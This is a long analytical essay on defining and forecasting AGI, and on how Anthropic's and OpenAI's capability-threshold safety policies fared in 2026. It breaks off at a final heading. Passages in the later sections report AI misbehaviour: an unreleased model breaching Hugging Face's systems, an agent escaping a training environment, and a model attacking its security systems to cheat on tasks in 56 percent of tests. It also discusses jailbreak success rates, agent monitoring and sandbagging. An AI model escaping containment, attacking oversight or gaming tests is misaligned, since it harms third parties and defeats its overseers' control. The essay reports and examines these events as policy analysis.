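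In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval extended to 60 hours. The interval was that wide because the model succeeded at more than 80 percent of the tasks, and too few were hard enough to show where it would fail. The model also got top marks on the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous research abilities in earlier models, so Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no, but a small survey of a company's own staff is a weak substitute for a test.

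Harder tests take a lot of time and money. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. Designing the tasks costs extra, and AI may be able to do them all before the test is ready. Researchers can instead measure how much AI helps people with real work, but these studies can take months, and companies may release better models in the meantime.

Unsolved problems avoid part of this difficulty because nobody has to know the answers in advance. Several models can try the same new problems at once, which makes the comparison fair. But once a solution is public, it can enter the training data, so each problem is useful for only one round. This resembles Newman's self-polluting milestones, since an AI that solves a problem also spoils it as a test for later models.

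### Better than the answer key

Even a test that AI hasn't saturated can fail once AI is better than the people who wrote the answers. Manheim imagines judging chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked from 1970 until the late 1990s. After that, some of the programs' best moves would have looked like mistakes to them. People can still measure chess programs by having them play one another and recording which one wins.

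Medicine often lacks a way to check answers independently of doctors' judgment. Suppose doctors label a set of scans as showing cancer or not, and 10 percent of their labels are wrong. In a test scored against those labels, an AI that is always right would score 90 percent, while an AI that copied the doctors, mistakes included, would score 100 percent and rank higher.

Doctors could discover the error by following up with the patients, because a cancer that only the AI had seen might become visible a year later. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to judge. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong for a patient, they will probably refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

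Manheim concludes that people probably won't know when AI becomes superhuman at most things. This is convincing where experts' opinions are the only standard, but some of the most dangerous abilities have clearer results. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, whatever experts think of the method. Superhuman political strategy would be much harder to recognise, because its effects might take years to appear and would also have many other causes.

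### Best performance and reliable performance

Tests that people find easy can still reveal weaknesses in AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, has 544 questions that people can easily answer, in 136 groups of four similar questions. Given several tries, the 18 models tested could solve nearly every question at least once, but they were often inconsistent when the researchers repeated a question or changed it slightly. The problems were concentrated in basic visual perception, where giving the models more time to think helped little. The researchers argue that people can trust a model in real use only if it succeeds every time.

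A small error rate can make a large difference. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 97 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will almost certainly succeed at least once in three tries (1 − 0.03³, or 99.997 percent). It will get all four questions in a family right 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). If a job has 100 steps of this kind and one mistake ruins it, the model will finish the job only 5 percent of the time.

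As with time horizons, the success rate that a threshold should require depends on its purpose. An attacker who can keep trying to break into a computer may need only one success. A self-sufficient AI population would need reliable performance, since a power station that ran correctly on only 97 percent of days would soon be in trouble. Walsh's bet with his hat doesn't specify a success rate, so it's unclear whether he would lose if Astra could do everything an eight-year-old can but made a silly mistake one time in thirty.

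### Comparing the definitions

Most of these problems come from details that a definition leaves out, such as which people to compare AI with and who chooses the tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a framework for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public dispute. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

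- Testability: competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- Generality: the AI must succeed across a range of areas fixed in advance, or in conditions it wasn't prepared for.
- Autonomy: the definition specifies whether the AI has to set its own goals.
- Comparison: it specifies the standard the AI must meet, such as the median adult or an expert.
- Stability: nobody can change the rule after seeing the results.

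The framework rates OpenAI's charter definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, as partial on all five criteria. It doesn't combine the ratings into a total. It separately records who wrote the definition, who would benefit from a particular verdict, who certifies that an AI has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule.

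Aguilera Briones tests the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Whether the claim holds depends on the type of AGI definition used.

| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Beating people at a set of tasks | Popular claims that AI beats the average person | Yes |
| Replacing paid workers | OpenAI's charter | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
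| Reaching a level of depth and breadth | Levels of AGI | No |
| Matching a person's range of mental abilities | The educated-adult score | No |
| Learning new skills efficiently | ARC-AGI | No |
| Nothing, because AGI isn't a useful category | Rejecting the question | No verdict |

The one clear "yes" comes from the type of definition with the worst ratings, largely because whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people. A weakness of the framework is that Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so nobody knows whether others would give the same ratings.

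The verdicts also rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry had then solved 24 percent of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8 percent on that test. The higher score doesn't by itself change the "no" for learning efficiency to a "yes", because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzle games covers only a few skills.

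ARC Prize is now planning harder tests. This is consistent with the stability criterion, even if critics could call it moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The drawback of this caution is that the tests can rule out AGI but no score can confirm it.

Huang's claim can't be rated on the five criteria because it had no definition. Aguilera Briones expects people to keep disagreeing about AGI however much evidence they collect, because the rival definitions reflect different values. September's dispute supports this prediction for AGI, but not for every threshold. Few people disputed that Astra had used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, because ARC Prize had fixed the games, the comparison group and the method of counting before Astra played.

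The framework is meant for public verdicts, such as those that decide contracts or bring regulations into force, where a false positive could be harmful. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection should meet a different standard and can reasonably allow more false positives.

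## Whether concrete thresholds improve forecasts

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October 2026, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions a year later, and by its count two of the previous ten came true, five partly did and three failed. Its rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that the AGI prediction has no conditions to check, because the report doesn't define the term.

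Such a prediction could be graded if it named a concrete ability. Naming one should also make different people's forecasts easier to compare, but a series of surveys of AI researchers shows that it doesn't always do so.

### Every task or every occupation

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, from 2016. The organisers wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents (15 percent of those contacted). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later surveys.

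The surveys asked about two defined thresholds instead of "AGI". AI reaches "high-level machine intelligence" when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. For both thresholds, the organisers told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Each respondent gave three pairs of answers, each consisting of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

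| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date forecast for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Few researchers can have noticed a contradiction, because the organisers put different versions of a question to different random groups.

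Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what caused the gap. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to make the same estimate for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. The question about tasks was also the only one that told them to assume science would continue without major disruption. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggested that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated adoption despite being told not to.

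Forecasts depend on how the question is worded, even when the threshold is precisely defined and stays the same. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, while the other half estimated the probabilities for given numbers of years. In 2023 the first group gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years.

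Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the later one. He proposed merging the two questions and publishing a range, with a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This range summarizes the surveyed researchers' answers more fairly, but its midpoint, 2073, is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right.

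### Newer surveys

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) about AI every month. Its definition of AGI is narrower than either of Grace's thresholds because it excludes physical work. It requires a commercially available AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

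Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75 percent chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050, the headline year, is therefore only about 40 percent, half of 80 percent. Interpolating between the published figures gives an even chance by about 2057, although combining medians in this way is rough.

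AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a survey in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2030, 17 years earlier than in Grace's 2023 survey. The newer survey defined the term as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task. The word "cognitive", which Grace's definition lacks, could explain part of the difference, but the surveys also had different respondents and took place at different times, so nobody can tell how much it explains.

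Forecasts are much easier to compare when several groups answer the same question about the same test. LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These differences reflect disagreement about AI rather than about the question's meaning.

Narrow questions can also show who was closer to the truth. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts said 81 percent or more, and a quarter said 30 percent or less. About 14 months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The Lean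 and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2023, Grace's respondents had given AI an even chance of solving such a problem within 27 years.

The proof counts against a forecast of 30 percent but doesn't refute it. If the yearly risk of the event was constant, a forecast of 30 percent by 2040 implied about a 3 percent chance of it happening that soon, and a forecast of 81 percent implied about a 12 percent chance. The result favours the higher forecast by roughly four to one.

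Accuracy on narrow questions may be weak evidence of who is right about broader ones, such as when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected it by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. They could agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what high scores would lead to, so the useful thresholds are ones on which the groups expect different results.

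### The fine print on forecasting sites

Forecasting sites need questions that someone can eventually settle. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of the site Metaculus to date a single unified system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90 percent on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to;
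- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

AI that gets perfect scores on the hardest contest mathematics can easily do SAT mathematics, but the other conditions caused arguments. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was resolved as "Ambiguous". Another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, remained undecided after closing with forecasters at 60 percent. Some forum commenters thought AI might already have passed the test, while others thought a judge could expose a chatbot just by asking it to break its company's rules.

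Traders on another site, Manifold, had similar trouble. In the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the result would depend on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

In an early 2025 copy of the question, Metaculus users' median date for the weak system was 2026. By that autumn it was October 2027, and a 2026 listing showed September 2027, with the question still open. AI improved greatly over this period, but the forecast date was no closer in 2026 than it had been in early 2025. One likely reason is that the remaining conditions depend on somebody testing a modern system on an old contest and an old video game, which AI companies have little reason to do.

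Metaculus has a harder version for "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki, its conditions include general robotic ability and a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio to try to unmask the AI. Critics consider this too strict because it requires robotics, which an AI could lack and still transform office work, and too lenient because it doesn't test whether an AI can carry out a long project or make a discovery. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the chance that it was too weak at 76 percent, but a group that small provides almost no evidence.

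The sites must therefore choose between conditions that anyone can check and conditions that match what people mean by AGI. LEAP keeps a broad definition and lets its panel vote on whether AI has met it. That postpones the argument until the vote, and forecasters have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress.

### Disagreement that "AGI" hides

Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a threshold because people can use the word "AGI" without discovering how much they disagree. At the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, noting in Planned Obsolescence that it couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the dispute very interesting. She argued that readers stop paying attention when they see phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks", and interpret them in wildly different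 ways. She thinks the most reliable way to describe an extreme ability is to illustrate the consequences that made people want to forecast it.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expected many people who say AGI is already here to find this crazy, and she considered that an advantage of the threshold.

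Cotra is right that the threshold exposes disagreement, as her debate with Lee about robots showed. It is less clear whether vivid descriptions make forecasts more accurate. Grace's respondents may have given later dates for occupations because they had just pictured surgeons and truck drivers. If so, the examples changed their answers by decades, and nobody knows whether that made them more accurate. Cotra's threshold is also much less useful for settling bets than for starting arguments, because of the ambiguous period she expects.

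*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three dates that people often mix up: when an AI with some ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. In exercises run in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

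The review contains examples of the confusion it describes. It says Grace's date for all occupations requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Another chapter gives Grace's date for every task as the date for a much easier standard from a different survey, AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Language models drafted most of the text and the RAND researchers checked and revised it, but people also make this mistake in their own writing.

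Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement about dates but not all of it. The forecasts themselves support this.

| Threshold | Forecasters | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's four conditions | Metaculus users, 2026 | 2027 |
| Better than humans at every cognitive task | AI Futures Project survey | 2030 |
| Metaculus's harder version | Metaculus users, 2026 | 2030 |
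| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra, 2026 | Before early 2036 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Most non-physical work, at expert level | LEAP experts, 2026 | About 2057 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Different definitions don't fully explain why forecasts of advanced AI disagree. If they did, harder thresholds would have later dates. But Cotra expects AI to run mines, chip factories and power stations without people some twenty years before the median LEAP expert expects it to master office work, an easier threshold. Clarifying terms would not reconcile these forecasts, though a reader might have assumed it would if both had been labelled "AGI".

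### What a sequence adds

A forecast that gives only one date doesn't show how long people will have between one event and the next. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. It then estimates how long after AGI several other events will happen.

| Event after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
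|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop AI from eliminating them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

People planning for mass unemployment need the second row, and those trying to prevent a takeover need the last. The sequence also makes the reasoning easier to check. Alexander expects regulation to slow the spread of AI, and partly bases the ten-year figure on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs. A reader who thinks AI could organise its own adoption can shorten that gap without changing the date for AGI.

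The medians can be added, giving 2044 for the last event, only if an early AGI always goes with a short gap. If the two were unrelated, the chance of the event by 2044 would be a little over one in three, because the gap is quite likely to last for decades. Similarly, the chance that humans lose the ability to stop AI by the end of 2030 is 25 percent if early AGI and short gaps always go together, but could be below 10 percent if they are unrelated. Alexander gives recursive self-improvement as a reason for both early AGI and short gaps, so on his view the chances are probably somewhere between these extremes.

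Comparing forecasts for different thresholds can also reveal mistakes. Metaculus users expected superintelligence about 28 months after the weak system, which would be January 2030. Their median date for the harder version of general AI was November 2030, ten months after superintelligence. Different people answered the questions, and a superintelligence might conceivably lack the robotic skills that version requires, but anyone using the dates to plan would still have to decide which one to believe.

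### Whether dates change decisions

Some people think this effort matters little. A campaigner for a pause in AI development argued that for at least two years the risk had been high enough to act on, and that few changes in forecasts should alter what anyone does. The campaigner thought a plan that has to change with every new model was too fragile to begin with, and had seen people abandon promising projects because the benefits would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster projects that turned out to be worse. Those people seemed to think that work unfinished by the median date would have no value.

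A critic replied that the mistake was to plan around one median year instead of a range of dates for several events. The critic also thought that careful forecasts had persuaded people in government to take AI seriously despite their many other problems. The campaigner doubted this, because giving a date leads people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies in more detail by comparing three dates for fully automated AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Recruiting students or supporting early-career politicians is much more valuable if automation comes on the later dates, while detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if it comes in 2027. Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came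 in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to concentrate power. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers may well meet this condition, but donors probably don't.

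These are rough guesses, and Forethought agrees that many strategies are worthwhile whichever date is right. The campaigner's argument is therefore a good reason not to react when a forecast moves by a few months, but a weak reason to ignore whether automation will take two years or twenty. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts often fail to influence a decision because they don't show how the decision would change the outcome. They recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as how the date would move under a different level of investment or after a diplomatic agreement. Forecasters can answer such questions only if they know which event they are predicting. In Grace's surveys, the choice between "task" and "occupation" changed the answer by far more than the 18 years between Forethought's earliest and latest cases.

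## Whether thresholds prompt action in time

Since 2023, leading AI companies have published safety policies built around if-then commitments, which are promises to act if a model reaches a capability threshold. Keeping such a promise may require a company to hold back a valuable product, whereas forecasters can misjudge a threshold by ten years without having to do anything about it. Some of the companies' models have now approached or crossed the thresholds, and the companies' responses are the best evidence so far on whether thresholds prompt action.

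To write an if-then commitment, a company starts from a harm, such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, and sets the threshold at an AI ability that would make that harm much more likely. The company then chooses tests that should show when a model is getting close, and lists the safeguards it will need by then. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards aren't good enough.

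People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment to act if a model reaches a threshold, because those who think no model ever will don't expect to have to act. The commitment also gives the company time to build safeguards before it needs them. But the company still has to recognise when a model has reached the threshold, and keep its promise once doing so has become expensive.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

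Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what safeguards a model several generations away would need.

When Anthropic released version 3 of the policy in February 2026, it reported that two of its original hopes had largely been fulfilled, namely that the policy would make safeguards a condition of launching its own models and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that each time a model crossed a threshold, more people would be persuaded of the danger, and that governments would help with the highest levels, where no company could provide the safeguards alone. By its own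 account, these hopes largely weren't fulfilled.

ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It put the safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

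Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers without one. Its admissions of failure are more persuasive than its claims of success because it had less reason to make them. The main admission was that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

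The problem was worst in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that better models are available by the end.

When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. Uncertainty was a much bigger obstacle to persuading others, as it had hoped to do. Suppose the tests leave a 40 percent chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Given the same threshold and evidence, a company that acts unless the chance is below 5 percent will add safeguards, while a government that wants to be 90 percent sure before it regulates will wait.

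Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it had in mind for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a RAND report on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. RAND says it is "currently not possible" to meet the strongest standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

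Version 3 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The stronger safeguards for each level of capability are among the recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its own progress towards them. It must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions.

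Anthropic was right to reject defining ASL-4 so loosely that it would be easy to meet. It also revised its policy before its models reached the higher levels, which is better than doing so afterwards. But under the usual design, a company that can't provide the required safeguards stops. Because Anthropic moved the hardest safeguards into a list of recommendations, it can reach a high level without them and still comply with its policy. It then has to explain the gap in a Risk Report, which is a real burden but a much smaller one than stopping.

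Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has not been settled either. In April 2026, the company clarified what the threshold meant. It published new wording in July and announced in November that it had crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical could open up an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

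Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, said this threshold "sounds extremely high". Less than seventeen months later, OpenAI had a model that met it.

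OpenAI hadn't yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model. If a model reached that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before that happened.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules |
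| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Launched Astra |

The first warning about OpenAI's Astra model came from a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described isolated test environments, tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

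Confirming the rating took another 25 days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

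That evidence is much clearer than anything Anthropic had in biology. A company can test a model's hacking ability by having it attack an isolated computer, but it can't test the model's advice on biological weapons by having someone make one. Astra's rating is therefore a good reason to think that companies can recognise a threshold in hacking, but a weak reason to think they can do so in biology or political persuasion.

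### Threshold or accident

During testing a few weeks before Astra's first warning, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold.

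OpenAI later explained that the two-week training pause followed the breach. The threshold had a clearer effect on Astra itself. On 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. The new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

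The breach also shows how an if-then commitment can fail without anyone breaking it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model responsible. Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI did notice another dangerous model in time that same summer. But a safeguard that a company turns on only for its most capable models doesn't help if the company is wrong about which models those are.

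OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. This partly supports the view that only a catastrophe will prompt action. But OpenAI didn't wait for a catastrophe on the scale its framework describes, and it restricted Astra although Astra had caused no accident.

OpenAI also had to decide who would check whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month before it needed to assess Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

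### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules. The company has a reasonable defence. It didn't conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and by then it had safeguards it considered sufficient. A total halt would also have stopped the research needed to make Astra safe. OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved projects to the new systems.

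OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required while it already had one. It had expected to do this earlier, and its framework had been in force for almost sixteen months when the first warning came. A company that waits until it has such a model has strong commercial reasons to choose safeguards it can build quickly. OpenAI also rated the model, judged the safeguards and approved the release itself. Its framework provides for an internal advisory group, but the company's leaders can reject the group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

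OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its decision. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent still got through. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also uses classifiers, watches for suspicious accounts and limits access. Whether these protections and the model's refusals together "sufficiently minimize" the risk is still a matter of judgement.

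The second set of tests examined what Astra might do without a malicious user. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. Even a hundred such tests with no attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and a model might behave better in a test than elsewhere. The framework lists deliberate underperformance in tests as a risk OpenAI needs to study.

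The release was also more limited than the launch suggested. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

The definition of Critical stayed almost the same from April 2025 to September 2026, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of moving the threshold to let Astra through. But OpenAI changed the response attached to it. The company applied "halt further development" as a pause for work that didn't meet its new rules, and promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework. Six weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework".

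The new approach would require structured safety documents before OpenAI continued any major run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would become "safety cases", detailed arguments like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. This could improve on thresholds alone, because the company would have to give evidence of safety even if its tests had missed a dangerous ability. But OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

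### How much time the thresholds bought

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote detailed safeguards for the next capability level and left those for the most dangerous level until later. This was understandable, since neither could know what a model several generations away would be like. The detailed levels worked fairly well, but problems arose at the levels the companies had left unfinished.

Astra counts against the claim that thresholds always come too late. The launch came 27 days after the first warning, far less than the 15 months it took to notice and respond in the earlier invented example. OpenAI could act that quickly because it owned the model and needed nobody else's agreement. It could reduce the danger from outsiders by deciding who had access. It couldn't have negotiated an international halt in 27 days, and restricting customers' access would do little about an AI that was dangerous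 inside the company.

Early warning matters more when the response takes longer. OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI chose High as a precursor because by then it needed to have made significant progress on the security and safety research that Critical would require. The warning helps only if the company then does the work and has enough time to finish it before a model reaches Critical.

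Competition can also weaken the response. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements. OpenAI would first have to confirm this, announce the change, and find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more careful than the other developer. The rule makes some sense for misuse, since criminals who can already use an unprotected model gain little from a second one, but less sense for a model that might act on its own, because every additional one is another source of danger.

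### Trusting a finding of low risk

A threshold prompts no action if a company wrongly concludes that its models are safely below it. Outsiders usually have to take the company's word for this, so METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is valuable. The review, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers hadn't intended.

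METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

A finding of low risk that rests on limited ability stops being reassuring once models become more able, which is when companies most need to know whether those models are safe. If Anthropic's safeguards had been the main reason for the low risk, they might have kept working for the next model. But the July finding rested mainly on limited ability, so it is of little use in judging the risk from models released a year later.

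METR also saw examples, left out of Anthropic's public report, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy deserves some credit for making such reports routine and providing for outside review. But METR couldn't make up for weak methods by reading about them, and a review gives little reassurance if the reviewer thinks the company is probably right but isn't sure anyone would notice if it were wrong.

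### Limits and delays proposed in late 2026

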